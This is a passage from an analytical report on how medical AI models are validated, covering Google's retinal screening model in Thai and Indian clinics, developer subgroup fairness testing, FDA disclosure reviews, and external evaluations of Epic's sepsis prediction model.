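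On 25,326 gradable images, the model had an AUROC of 0.987 for referable retinopathy. Its sensitivity was 96.8% and its specificity 95.6%, compared with 73.4% and 98.0% for the human graders. The graders' sensitivities ranged from 41% to 91%. Of 602 images showing severe or proliferative disease, the graders would have failed to refer 73 and the model 20.

The reference standard inflated the sensitivity of both the model and the local graders. Retinal specialists judged the images on which the model and the local grader disagreed about referable disease, but only a small sample of those on which they agreed. For the rest, the shared grade counted as the truth, so a case that both had missed counted as a healthy eye. When Ruamviboonsuk's group used the sample to estimate how many such cases there were, the model's sensitivity fell from 97% to 86.2%, still well above the graders', which fell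 to 61.1%.

The restriction to gradable photographs matters even more. The group began with 29,943 photographs and dropped 4,595 of them, about 15%, because the local grader, the model or both could not grade them. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model rejected 3,356 images (11%) and the local graders 2,830 (9%). Most of the model's rejections seem to have been reasonable. Specialists reviewed 603 photographs that the model had rejected and the local grader had accepted, and they agreed with the model's rejection of 547.

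Ruamviboonsuk's group acknowledge that these exclusions may have inflated the model's performance. When they calculated the sample size, they assumed that 20% of images would be ungradable and enlarged the sample to compensate. A clinic cannot make up for an ungradable image by adding other patients, because the patient whose image it is still needs a result.

Suppose 100 people with referable disease come to a clinic, and the model rejects the photographs of 20 and flags 78 of the other 80. Its sensitivity on gradable images is 97.5%, regardless of what happens to the 20 patients whose photographs it rejected. If all 20 travel to a specialist, 98 of the 100 people get care. If only half do, 88 get care, and if none do, 78 get care.

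The first test gave good evidence that the model could read retinal photographs of Thai patients across many cameras and regions, but it did not cover how long an upload takes or what happens to a patient whose photograph is too dark.

### Nurses in eleven clinics

Over eight months, Beede and colleagues regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. The team came mostly from Google and partnered with the health ministry.

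The model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms, and the model's developers had set it to reject images below a certain quality. Patients whose images were rejected were told they would have to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. They were especially frustrated when the model rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease.

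The specialists' verdicts in the first test suggest that many of these refusals were technically correct. But the nurses' objection was also reasonable, because a photograph can be too poor to grade confidently and still make an urgent trip across the province seem unnecessary.

Slow internet connections were another problem at several clinics because the system sent each image over the internet for processing. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

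In response, the researchers changed the rules of the accuracy study that was also running in the clinics. Eye specialists now reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and the patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This was better for patients, but it returned some of the work to the specialists whose shortage was the reason for using the model.

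When the system worked, nurses liked it. They could refer a patient with a positive result immediately, and several hoped to use its grades to back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the fieldwork came too late because nurses and patients could have warned the developers about these problems before the system reached a clinic. Beede and colleagues present the timing as a strength, since they found the problems in a supervised study before any wide rollout. Both positions are reasonable, but Okolo is surely right that some of the problems were avoidable. Checking the lighting and upload speed in a few clinics takes days and does not require patients who depend on the result.

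Rejected images are a problem in rich countries too. In an American study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. One difference was that the specialty clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

### Live screening at nine sites

The third test measured accuracy on patients as they came in. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on the model's use at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The study overlapped with the fieldwork, although its results came out two years later. The analysis covered 7,651 patients, who got their result during the visit. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard, and a separate group of specialists provided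 the reference standard.

In the clinics, the model classified 94.7% of patients correctly for vision-threatening disease, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists who reviewed the images had almost the same specificity (95.5%) but a lower sensitivity (84.8%). The model had been slightly more accurate on stored images, with a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 98.2%. A buyer who had seen only the stored-image results would have predicted the model's accuracy in the clinics fairly well, but would not have known about the queues.

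The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. In the first test, only about 12% of gradable images showed moderate or worse retinopathy. One figure counts patients and the other counts images, but the gap suggests that much of the specialists' new workload came from something other than retinopathy. A hospital planning its eye clinic would need the referral rate, which it could not work out from the model's 94.7% accuracy.

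The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the model led to more people being screened or fewer going blind. It excluded patients with known advanced disease and those whose eyes staff could not photograph. A specialist checked every image, so the study also provides little evidence about how safe the model would be if a clinic relied on the model alone.

### After 600,000 patients

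The Thai tests are several years old, and the model has since come into wider use. In *Google Research at The Check Up*, Hassidim and Chou (2026) report more than a million screenings in total across India, Thailand and Australia. The best evidence on its performance in routine use comes from Aravind Eye Hospitals, a group in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that had screened over 600,000 people with it.

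Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew random samples of images about once a quarter from 2019 to mid-2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image. The final set had one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. The model graded all 146 of these cases high enough for a referral, including four that it graded as moderate.

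The model missed none of the 146 cases, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this advanced, and 2% of that number is more than 400 people. They also kept only images on which all three ophthalmologists reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the model still works well on the patients it now screens.

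The model still rejected 20.9% of the images, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because cataracts and small pupils make older eyes harder to photograph. A comparison of age groups that used only gradable images would not show this difference.

The paper's counts also allow a rough estimate of the share of referrals caused by rejected images. The model rejected 947 images, graded 674 as moderate or worse, and found macular oedema in 463, with an unknown overlap between the last two groups. If each image represented one referral decision, rejections would account for about half of all referrals. The real share may be lower, because staff could take up to three photographs per eye and then dilate the pupil, so some rejected images may have been followed by usable ones.

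Brant and colleagues point out that this is partly a choice, because the developers set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the grades. A hospital could in principle have it lowered. Fewer patients would then make unnecessary trips, but the model would grade worse photographs and probably make more mistakes on them.

| Test of Google's model | Sensitivity, vision-threatening disease | Specificity | Images the model rejected |
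|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Thai images, 2015 and 2017 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 11% |
| Observation in 11 Thai clinics | not measured | not measured | over 20% |
| Live screening at nine Thai sites | 91.4% | 95.4% | 8% to 39% |
| Routine use in India, 2019–2023 | 95.9% | 94.9% | 20.9% |

The range for live screening comes from Retinal Physician. Accuracy barely changes across the rows of the table, but the rejection rate is roughly twice as high in the clinic as in the archive.

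Nobody appears to have published comparable monitoring of the model in live use in Thailand. The closest study is *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (2020), which predates the rollout and tested the model on stored images of people whom the programme had screened twice, two years apart. In Brant's summary, sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) reports that Google and a Thai licensee plan to screen about a million people in underserved communities over ten years. HIT Consultant adds that Google is working with the health ministry to bring the model into public hospitals. Good results from Tamil Nadu are encouraging for those patients, but their clinics will have different cameras, staff and referral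 rules.

### An Indian-trained model on French photographs

Retinal models can also lose accuracy when moved from a lower-income country to a high-income one. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 2,930 images from APTOS, a public Indian collection, and tested it on 1,744 images from Messidor-2, a French one.

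| Referable retinopathy | Indian test images | French images | French images, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.984 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Sensitivity | 92.7% | 35.0% | 67.6% |
| Specificity | 93.9% | 96.6% | 77.7% |

At its original settings, the network missed about two out of three French cases, partly because it gave nearly all the French images very low scores. The best threshold was 0.187 for the Indian images and 0.007 for the French ones. Choosing a new threshold using French labels nearly doubled the sensitivity, but the network had also become worse at ranking images with disease above those without, as it had in Vietnam. By the same bell-curve formula, restoring sensitivity to 92.7% would leave specificity at only about 39%.

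The 35.0% was also a lucky result. Boumeshed and colleagues trained the network four times with different random starting points. The four versions did almost equally well on Indian images, but their sensitivity on French images ranged from 16% to 35%. Sensitivity also fell from 35.0% to 21.9% when the researchers left out a contrast-adjustment step for the French images.

This was a research model that is not sold, and the French photographs were not unusually hard. Brant's comparison of earlier tests includes a 2016 test of Google's model on 1,748 French images, which appear to be the same collection. At one setting, Google's model had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9%. The two tests used different reference grades, but that can hardly explain a gap of 61 points. Google's much larger and more varied training set is a more likely reason, though the comparison cannot prove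 it. A ministry would therefore learn little about one retinal product from the failure of another.

### Who could repeat the Thai tests

Google staff worked on all three tests in Thailand. Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok was the main clinical partner in the accuracy studies, and the health ministry's programme supplied the patients. Google and the hospital funded the live study. Google had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, but it also published the most damaging evidence, and nobody could have changed the study rules so quickly without its cooperation.

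Few developers could afford all of this. The live study needed nine sites, more than 15 months, specialists to read every image, and then more specialists to set the reference standard. The Indian monitoring required three ophthalmologists to read each of 4,537 images, more than 13,000 readings in all, to capture 146 severe cases. Even with Google's backing, Brant and colleagues call the process costly.

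Testing on stored images is cheaper, but the images have to exist. Thailand had a diabetes registry, a free screening programme in every province and archives of photographs from each region. England also had images from its national programme, which evaluators used to compare eight products. A country with no screening programme has no such archive. A small developer can use public collections, as Boumeshed's group at a university in Algeria did, but those images come from patients in other countries.

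Less wealthy health systems have done some testing of their own. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, includes studies of other retinal products in Zambia, Rwanda, Brazil and India. One Indian study of 5,029 participants reported 92% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Another product ran offline with a smartphone-based camera, which would avoid the slow uploads that delayed the Thai clinics. But the reviewers could not pool the results because several studies had not published basic counts or uncertainty ranges.

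The problems that Beede's team found are the easiest to look for. A clinic can count rejected photographs without a specialist or a reference standard. With about 250 patients, it can estimate a rejection rate of 20% to within five percentage points, and a busy clinic could see that many in a week or two. Over the same period, it could record how long uploads take and how many patients say they cannot make a second trip. Even a clinic with no research staff could do this before it signs a contract. It would also need to find out whether the nearest eye hospital can treat the people it refers.

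## Subgroup tests run by the developer

Google ran or helped run every Thai test of its eye model, and there is a good case for expecting other developers to do the same. The developer holds the model and will earn the money from sales. One test can inform every hospital considering the model, whereas fifty hospitals testing it separately would mostly repeat each other's work. If the developer finds before launch that the model misses more disease in women than in men, it can retrain the model. A hospital that finds the same fault after buying can usually only change the threshold or stop using the model.

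A developer seldom has data on patients from every country where it hopes to sell its model, so it tests the model on subgroups of patients at home instead. It reasons that a model that works equally well for Black, white and Asian patients in Boston should also work in Nairobi and Hanoi.

### How a subgroup test works

The developer keeps the model and its threshold fixed and calculates sensitivity and specificity for each group. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, describes such a test on X-rays from Stanford. The researchers set one threshold for all patients, at which the model wrongly flagged 20% of those without the condition. For fluid around the lungs, the model's score (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

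*AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out that two groups can have the same AUROC but very different shares of missed cases at the clinic's threshold, so a developer that reports only an AUROC for each group can miss this difference. Reporting only the gap between groups can also mislead, because a model that misses 40% of cases in every group has no gap. In the tests described in *FairLLaVA* (2026), several general-purpose models had small gaps between groups on X-rays from Boston but performed far worse overall than the best models.

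Where a disease is more common in one group than another, the developer must also choose what to equalise. If the two clinics in the earlier example were two groups of patients in one hospital, the model would have the same error rates in both, but a flagged patient would have a 43% chance of disease in one group and 6% in the other. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain why, when disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise both its error rates and the chance of disease that a given score indicates.

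They also show that error rates that are equal across groups in the original population should stay equal when the disease becomes more or less common, as long as the model's input data for ill and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. A developer that extrapolates from Asian patients in Boston to patients in Hanoi therefore assumes that people labelled Asian in Boston have similar disease to patients in Hanoi, and that the hospitals' machines record both groups in a similar way.

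### What "Asian" means in Boston and in Hanoi

The medical half of that assumption is doubtful. Bostonians recorded as "Asian" may have family from India, Korea or the Philippines, and they use the same hospitals as everyone else in the city. A patient in Hanoi may arrive later in an illness, or with a disease that Boston's doctors rarely see. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the team that tested the Oxford COVID-19 model) point out that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and that the link can vary with place and time.

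Subgroup labels can be guesses. In their review of deployed models, Chen and colleagues inferred race from the patients' country when a study did not report it. Their comparison of accuracy across racial groups is therefore partly a comparison of countries.

A model's performance may vary more with the equipment used than with patients' demographics. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model whose developers found broadly even results by age, sex and race at a New York hospital. The main gaps were between makes of scanner, for two types of MRI scan. Most of the training images came from Siemens machines, so a country that uses other makes could get worse results for every group of patients, and a table of results by race would not show this.

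Bachina, Garin and colleagues tested the racial labels more directly in *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 conference abstract. They used three American collections of chest X-rays to train models that infer a patient's sex, age or race from the image, then ran the models on seven collections from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam.

Predictions of sex and age carried over well to the foreign collections. The AUROC for sex was above 0.98 in the American tests and above 0.90 on most of the foreign collections, and for age it was above 0.80 on both. For race it was above 0.82 in the United States, but abroad the predicted mix of races was far from the mix expected from census figures. The model should have classified nearly everyone in the five Asian collections as Asian, because over 99% of people in those countries would fall under that American category.

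This suggests that the models had not learned to recognise "Asian" or "Black" patients by a physical sign that looks the same everywhere. Some of what they learned may reflect how American hospitals X-ray different patients. The evidence is uneven, though, because Bachina and colleagues compared the predictions with national census shares rather than the patients' own labels. Census shares are good enough for Japan, but the patients at one Spanish hospital may not resemble Spain's population as a whole.

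The abstract also describes no test of diagnosis. A model could be unable to predict race from X-rays in Hanoi and still detect pneumonia there. The result weakens the inference from American racial groups to foreign populations, and the case for any training method meant to make a model fairer by hiding race as it appears in American X-rays.

### Whether fairness at home holds elsewhere

To test diagnosis, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with nothing wrong. They used six training methods, several of which aim to make results more even between groups. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of errors that leave a sick patient untreated, such as a missed collapsed lung.

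On data from the setting where the model was trained, standard training left a gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults in how often the model missed an enlarged heart. Some fairness methods closed the gap with little loss of AUROC. This supports the case for validation by the developer, since a hospital without access to the model's training could not have closed the gap.

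The team then tried the models on five other collections, three American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere, so a developer could safely have picked the fairest model from the Boston results. For a collapsed lung and groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one. In the other eight, fairness carried over reasonably well.

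A model trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly classified sick women and sick men there as healthy at rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other. In Boston, the error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Even honest and correct subgroup results from Stanford would therefore have misled a Boston hospital about the gap between women and men.

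The study is weaker evidence about lower-income countries than its range of datasets suggests, because Vietnamese images make up only about 1% of the 497,000 in the five outside collections. Only the Boston and Stanford collections included data on race, so the team could not measure racial gaps outside the United States. The team also tested research models, not products on sale.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no outside data. Among models with a good AUROC, they chose the one whose internal summary of the image contained the least information about the patient's group. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, condition and attribute, this gave smaller gaps between groups on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data.

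Parikh and colleagues think removing group information from a model is risky as a general aim. Suppose a disease affects 20% of men and 5% of women. If the model's internal summary contains no information about sex, the model must flag the same share of men and women, and its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 15 percentage points. In a non-medical test on Dutch census records, removing the group information lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the method looked good in earlier work because it had failed to remove the information. The two findings can both be right if removing some of the information helps but removing all of it hurts.

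Subgroup results from the developer's own institution sometimes hold elsewhere. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes software for detecting a weak heart on chest CT scans. At a second institution, the software performed best for men and for people over 65, much as it had at the first. But a developer with data from only one institution cannot tell whether its model will behave like this one or like the one from Stanford.

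### A reassuring result from twenty patients

Many subgroup tests are too small to show how well a model works for each subgroup, even in the population where it was developed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale by July 2023. Fewer than half of the public summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300.

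Suppose a developer tests its model on 300 patients. Of these, 100 are ill, and 20 of the ill patients are Asian. The model flags 18 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80, so its sensitivity is 90% in both groups. The developer reports that it found no difference.

If the model detects the disease in 18 of 20 ill Asian patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 99%, so it might miss almost a third of such patients instead of a tenth. If its true sensitivity for them were 75%, a test of this size would still show 85% or better more than one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 75%, the developer would need about 100 ill patients in each group. If 2% of people have the disease, that means testing about 5,000 people per group.

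Developers and researchers often skip the sample size calculation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 131 studies of approved eye-imaging products. Only 29 included the calculation, and five of those did not reach their target sample size.

Small groups can also produce false alarms. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 24-point difference between women and men in how often a model missed multiple lung nodules. The paper gives a range of 22.5 to 26 points, but only 102 images showed multiple nodules, so the real margin of error is probably 10 to 20 points either way.

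### What developers disclose

A buyer can judge a subgroup test only if the developer publishes it, and most developers do not. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) reviewed the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The summaries for 26 of them (15.5%) gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients, up from 3.6% in a review of earlier devices.

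In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on fairness, mostly subgroup results. They excluded 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence of any kind and report finding fairness evidence in 25% of the rest, which is 12% of all 1,105. Among the summaries they kept, the share with fairness evidence rose from 13% for 2021 to 34% for 2025.

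Japanese hospitals get even less information from developers. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the package inserts of 20 approved products. Three inserts named the country the test patients came from. One of these was for software that looks for lung nodules on CT scans, and its test patients came from the United States. Three inserts gave results by make of scanner, but none gave them by age, sex or ethnicity.

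| Survey | Products | Gave patients' race, ethnicity or nationality | Gave results by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States, 1995 to mid-2023 | 691 | 31 (4.5%) | 60 (8.7%), of which 17 by race or ethnicity |
| Almarie and colleagues, United States, 2024 | 168 | 26 (15.5%) | not counted |
| Salih and colleagues, United States, 2021–2025 | 1,105 | not counted | at most 130 (12%) |
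| Kikuchi and colleagues, Japanese radiology, to 2024 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 0 |

When a public summary reports no subgroup test, the developer may still have run one, but a health ministry in another country has no results to evaluate.

Prospective trials, which follow patients as they come in, are rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, though their table lists four of those trials as retrospective. Nine of the 34 reported a subgroup analysis, three of them by race or ethnicity. Twenty-three took place only in the United States. The "3" in the title refers to trials that measured something patients would notice, such as death or serious illness.

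The figure of 34 is probably too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in FDA documents and did not look for unregistered studies. It also does not count subgroup tests. Developers mostly test image-reading software on stored images, where they can compare groups without running a trial. But tests on stored images would not have revealed the rejected photographs and slow uploads in the Thai clinics, and for nearly all of these devices, no public evidence shows that the developer looked for such problems.

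### Why developers stop early

Whatever the law requires, developers have commercial reasons to do little testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a start-up by whether it has FDA clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices with or without evidence that patients benefit. Large trials are expensive, and the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time one ends. Developers also use FDA clearance to sell in lower-income countries, many of which lack the means to assess the software themselves, and after a sale the developer has little to gain from a test that might undo it.

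The risk of a recall ought to give developers a reason to test subgroups. Lin and colleagues list a typical recall reason for each of 40 AI devices, including weak batteries, wrong doses and scans that opened under another patient's name. None of the reasons concerns lower accuracy in a particular group of patients. Such gaps in accuracy may be rare, but more likely hardly anyone can detect them. A hospital would have to confirm the diagnoses of many patients in each group and then compare the device's accuracy between groups, which is the work that buyers hoped the developer had done.

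### Broader training data, foreign test sites and plain labels

One reply is that developers should train on more patients from more places, so that fewer populations are new to the model. Some evidence supports this. Google's eye model did well on French photographs, while a small network trained only on Indian photographs did poorly on them. In the brain-scan study, the gaps between scanners corresponded to the make-up of the training data.

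A model that can recognise a wide range of conditions may still perform unevenly across patient groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested one that needs no disease labels for training. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it matched or beat radiologists at finding several conditions, but its performance varied more between groups than theirs did. On Spanish X-rays, the gap between women and men was over five points for 31 of 48 findings, though some of these gaps will be noise from small samples.

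Developers can also add artificial images for groups with few real ones in the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, and reported fairer results on data that differed from the training data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* combined 565,000 artificial chest X-rays with 66,000 real ones. This may well help a group that is small in the training data, but it is much less likely to help one that is missing, because the image generator was not trained on images of those patients or from their clinics' machines.

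A developer that tests its model at several foreign sites before launch no longer has to assume that a label means the same thing in two countries. Some developers already do this. Ong and colleagues list several eye products tested in three or more countries, including Google's, which was tested in four, but seven of the 36 products they found had no published evaluation.

Cost is the main obstacle. To compare women and men in five countries, with 100 ill patients per group, a developer needs 1,000 ill patients. If 20% of those tested are ill, the developer needs reference standard results for 5,000 people. A large company can afford this, but many start-ups cannot. Good results in five countries would still be only moderate evidence about a sixth, given how widely the COVID-19 death models varied across the nine countries in the WHO study.

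It takes developers very little effort to state where a model has not been tested. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* proposes a label on medical AI software stating how the developer's data source recorded race and ethnicity, or that the developer does not know. The same label could list the countries, types of clinic and makes of machine in the test data. A ministry in Hanoi would find "no patients from South-East Asia, no portable X-ray machines" more useful than a table of American racial groups, because it would then know what its own test has to cover.

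## A sepsis model checked by American hospitals

Large American hospitals are better placed than almost anyone to test a model on their own patients, because they have years of electronic records and staff who can analyse them. Yet hundreds of hospitals had adopted a sepsis warning model before a University of Michigan test, published in 2021, showed that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that about one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis. Prompt antibiotics and fluids can save lives. No single test confirms the diagnosis, and doctors can often be sure of it only afterwards, when they can see both the infection and the organ damage.

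Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software and has about 41% of the American inpatient market, released the first version of the model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record. Epic fitted it to data from three health care organisations that it has not named. The model gave each inpatient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. Each patient collects dozens of scores, so an evaluator must choose which to count, usually the highest before some cut-off time.

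### What Michigan found, and why Epic's figures were better

The Michigan test covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63.

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but flagged only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%, and an alert raised the chance of sepsis from 7% to 12%. A doctor who examined every patient at the first alert would see eight patients for each one with sepsis. A doctor who responded to every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated promptly.

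Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Michigan's threshold was low, but a higher one would have missed even more cases and left the AUROC at 0.63. The South Carolina study measured patient outcomes, which matter more than accuracy, but an association at one health system is modest evidence that Epic's model improves them.

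Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, gave two reasons for the gap in AUROC. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores that came too late to serve as a warning.

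Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
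| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row is better than any Epic reported, and the result in the last row is no better than guessing. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is a loss of 68% of the model's ranking ability. This is close to the 73% that the Oxford COVID-19 model lost in Ho Chi Minh City, although both sepsis figures come from the same model and the same patients.

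This is partly because the first version used antibiotics as an input. In 85% of the sepsis stays, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so many high scores probably reflected a doctor's suspicion. Some of the final drop to 0.47 may instead be because the model had fewer test results so early in a stay.

A model's score can be too late even if it comes before the formal start of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories drawn from real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis.

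Singh thought the definition used in Epic's analysis was of little use to a hospital or its patients, but did not think the analysis was wrong. That seems fair, because a hospital buys an early warning to learn something its doctors do not already suspect. Testing for this requires comparing the times of every score and every order, which hospitals with electronic records have.

### Nine hospitals, then a new version

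A single hospital could not tell whether its result was typical. A later study ran the first version of the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the least sepsis (4% to 5%).

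The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A likely reason is that sepsis is harder to pick out among people who are already very ill. The COVID-19 model had a similar difficulty in Vietnamese intensive care units. None of the nine hospitals could have seen the sepsis model's pattern in its own data.

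Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests and found an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. This average is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the eleven results come from that one network, and the other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods. But every result in the pool fell below Epic's range.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic can tune it to a hospital's past patients before launch. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each with its own tuned copy. To compare results across sites, the researchers found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

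| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor's first relevant order. Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, were a reasonable guide to its performance at these sites.

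Copying another hospital's threshold would still have been a mistake. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

The last row of the table matters as much as the AUROC. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the test left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means that the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all patients with sepsis. A hospital with a slow laboratory would have more of these excluded cases. Google's eye model raised the same problem in Thailand when it rejected photographs.

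All four systems had tuned the model, so their results do not show how it performs as delivered. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but it averaged 0.62 when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which hospitals often do to spare their staff, lowered this average to 0.53.

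Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. Half of the patients without sepsis went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while those with sepsis typically stayed for almost a week. The first method suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second is closer to a nurse's experience of repeated alerts. But two hospitals with the same scores for the same patients could report 0.86 and 0.62, depending on which method they used.

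In Boston, the model also performed worse among patients over 69 than among patients overall. This group had more than half of the sepsis cases, and its AUROC was 0.75 even by the more generous method.

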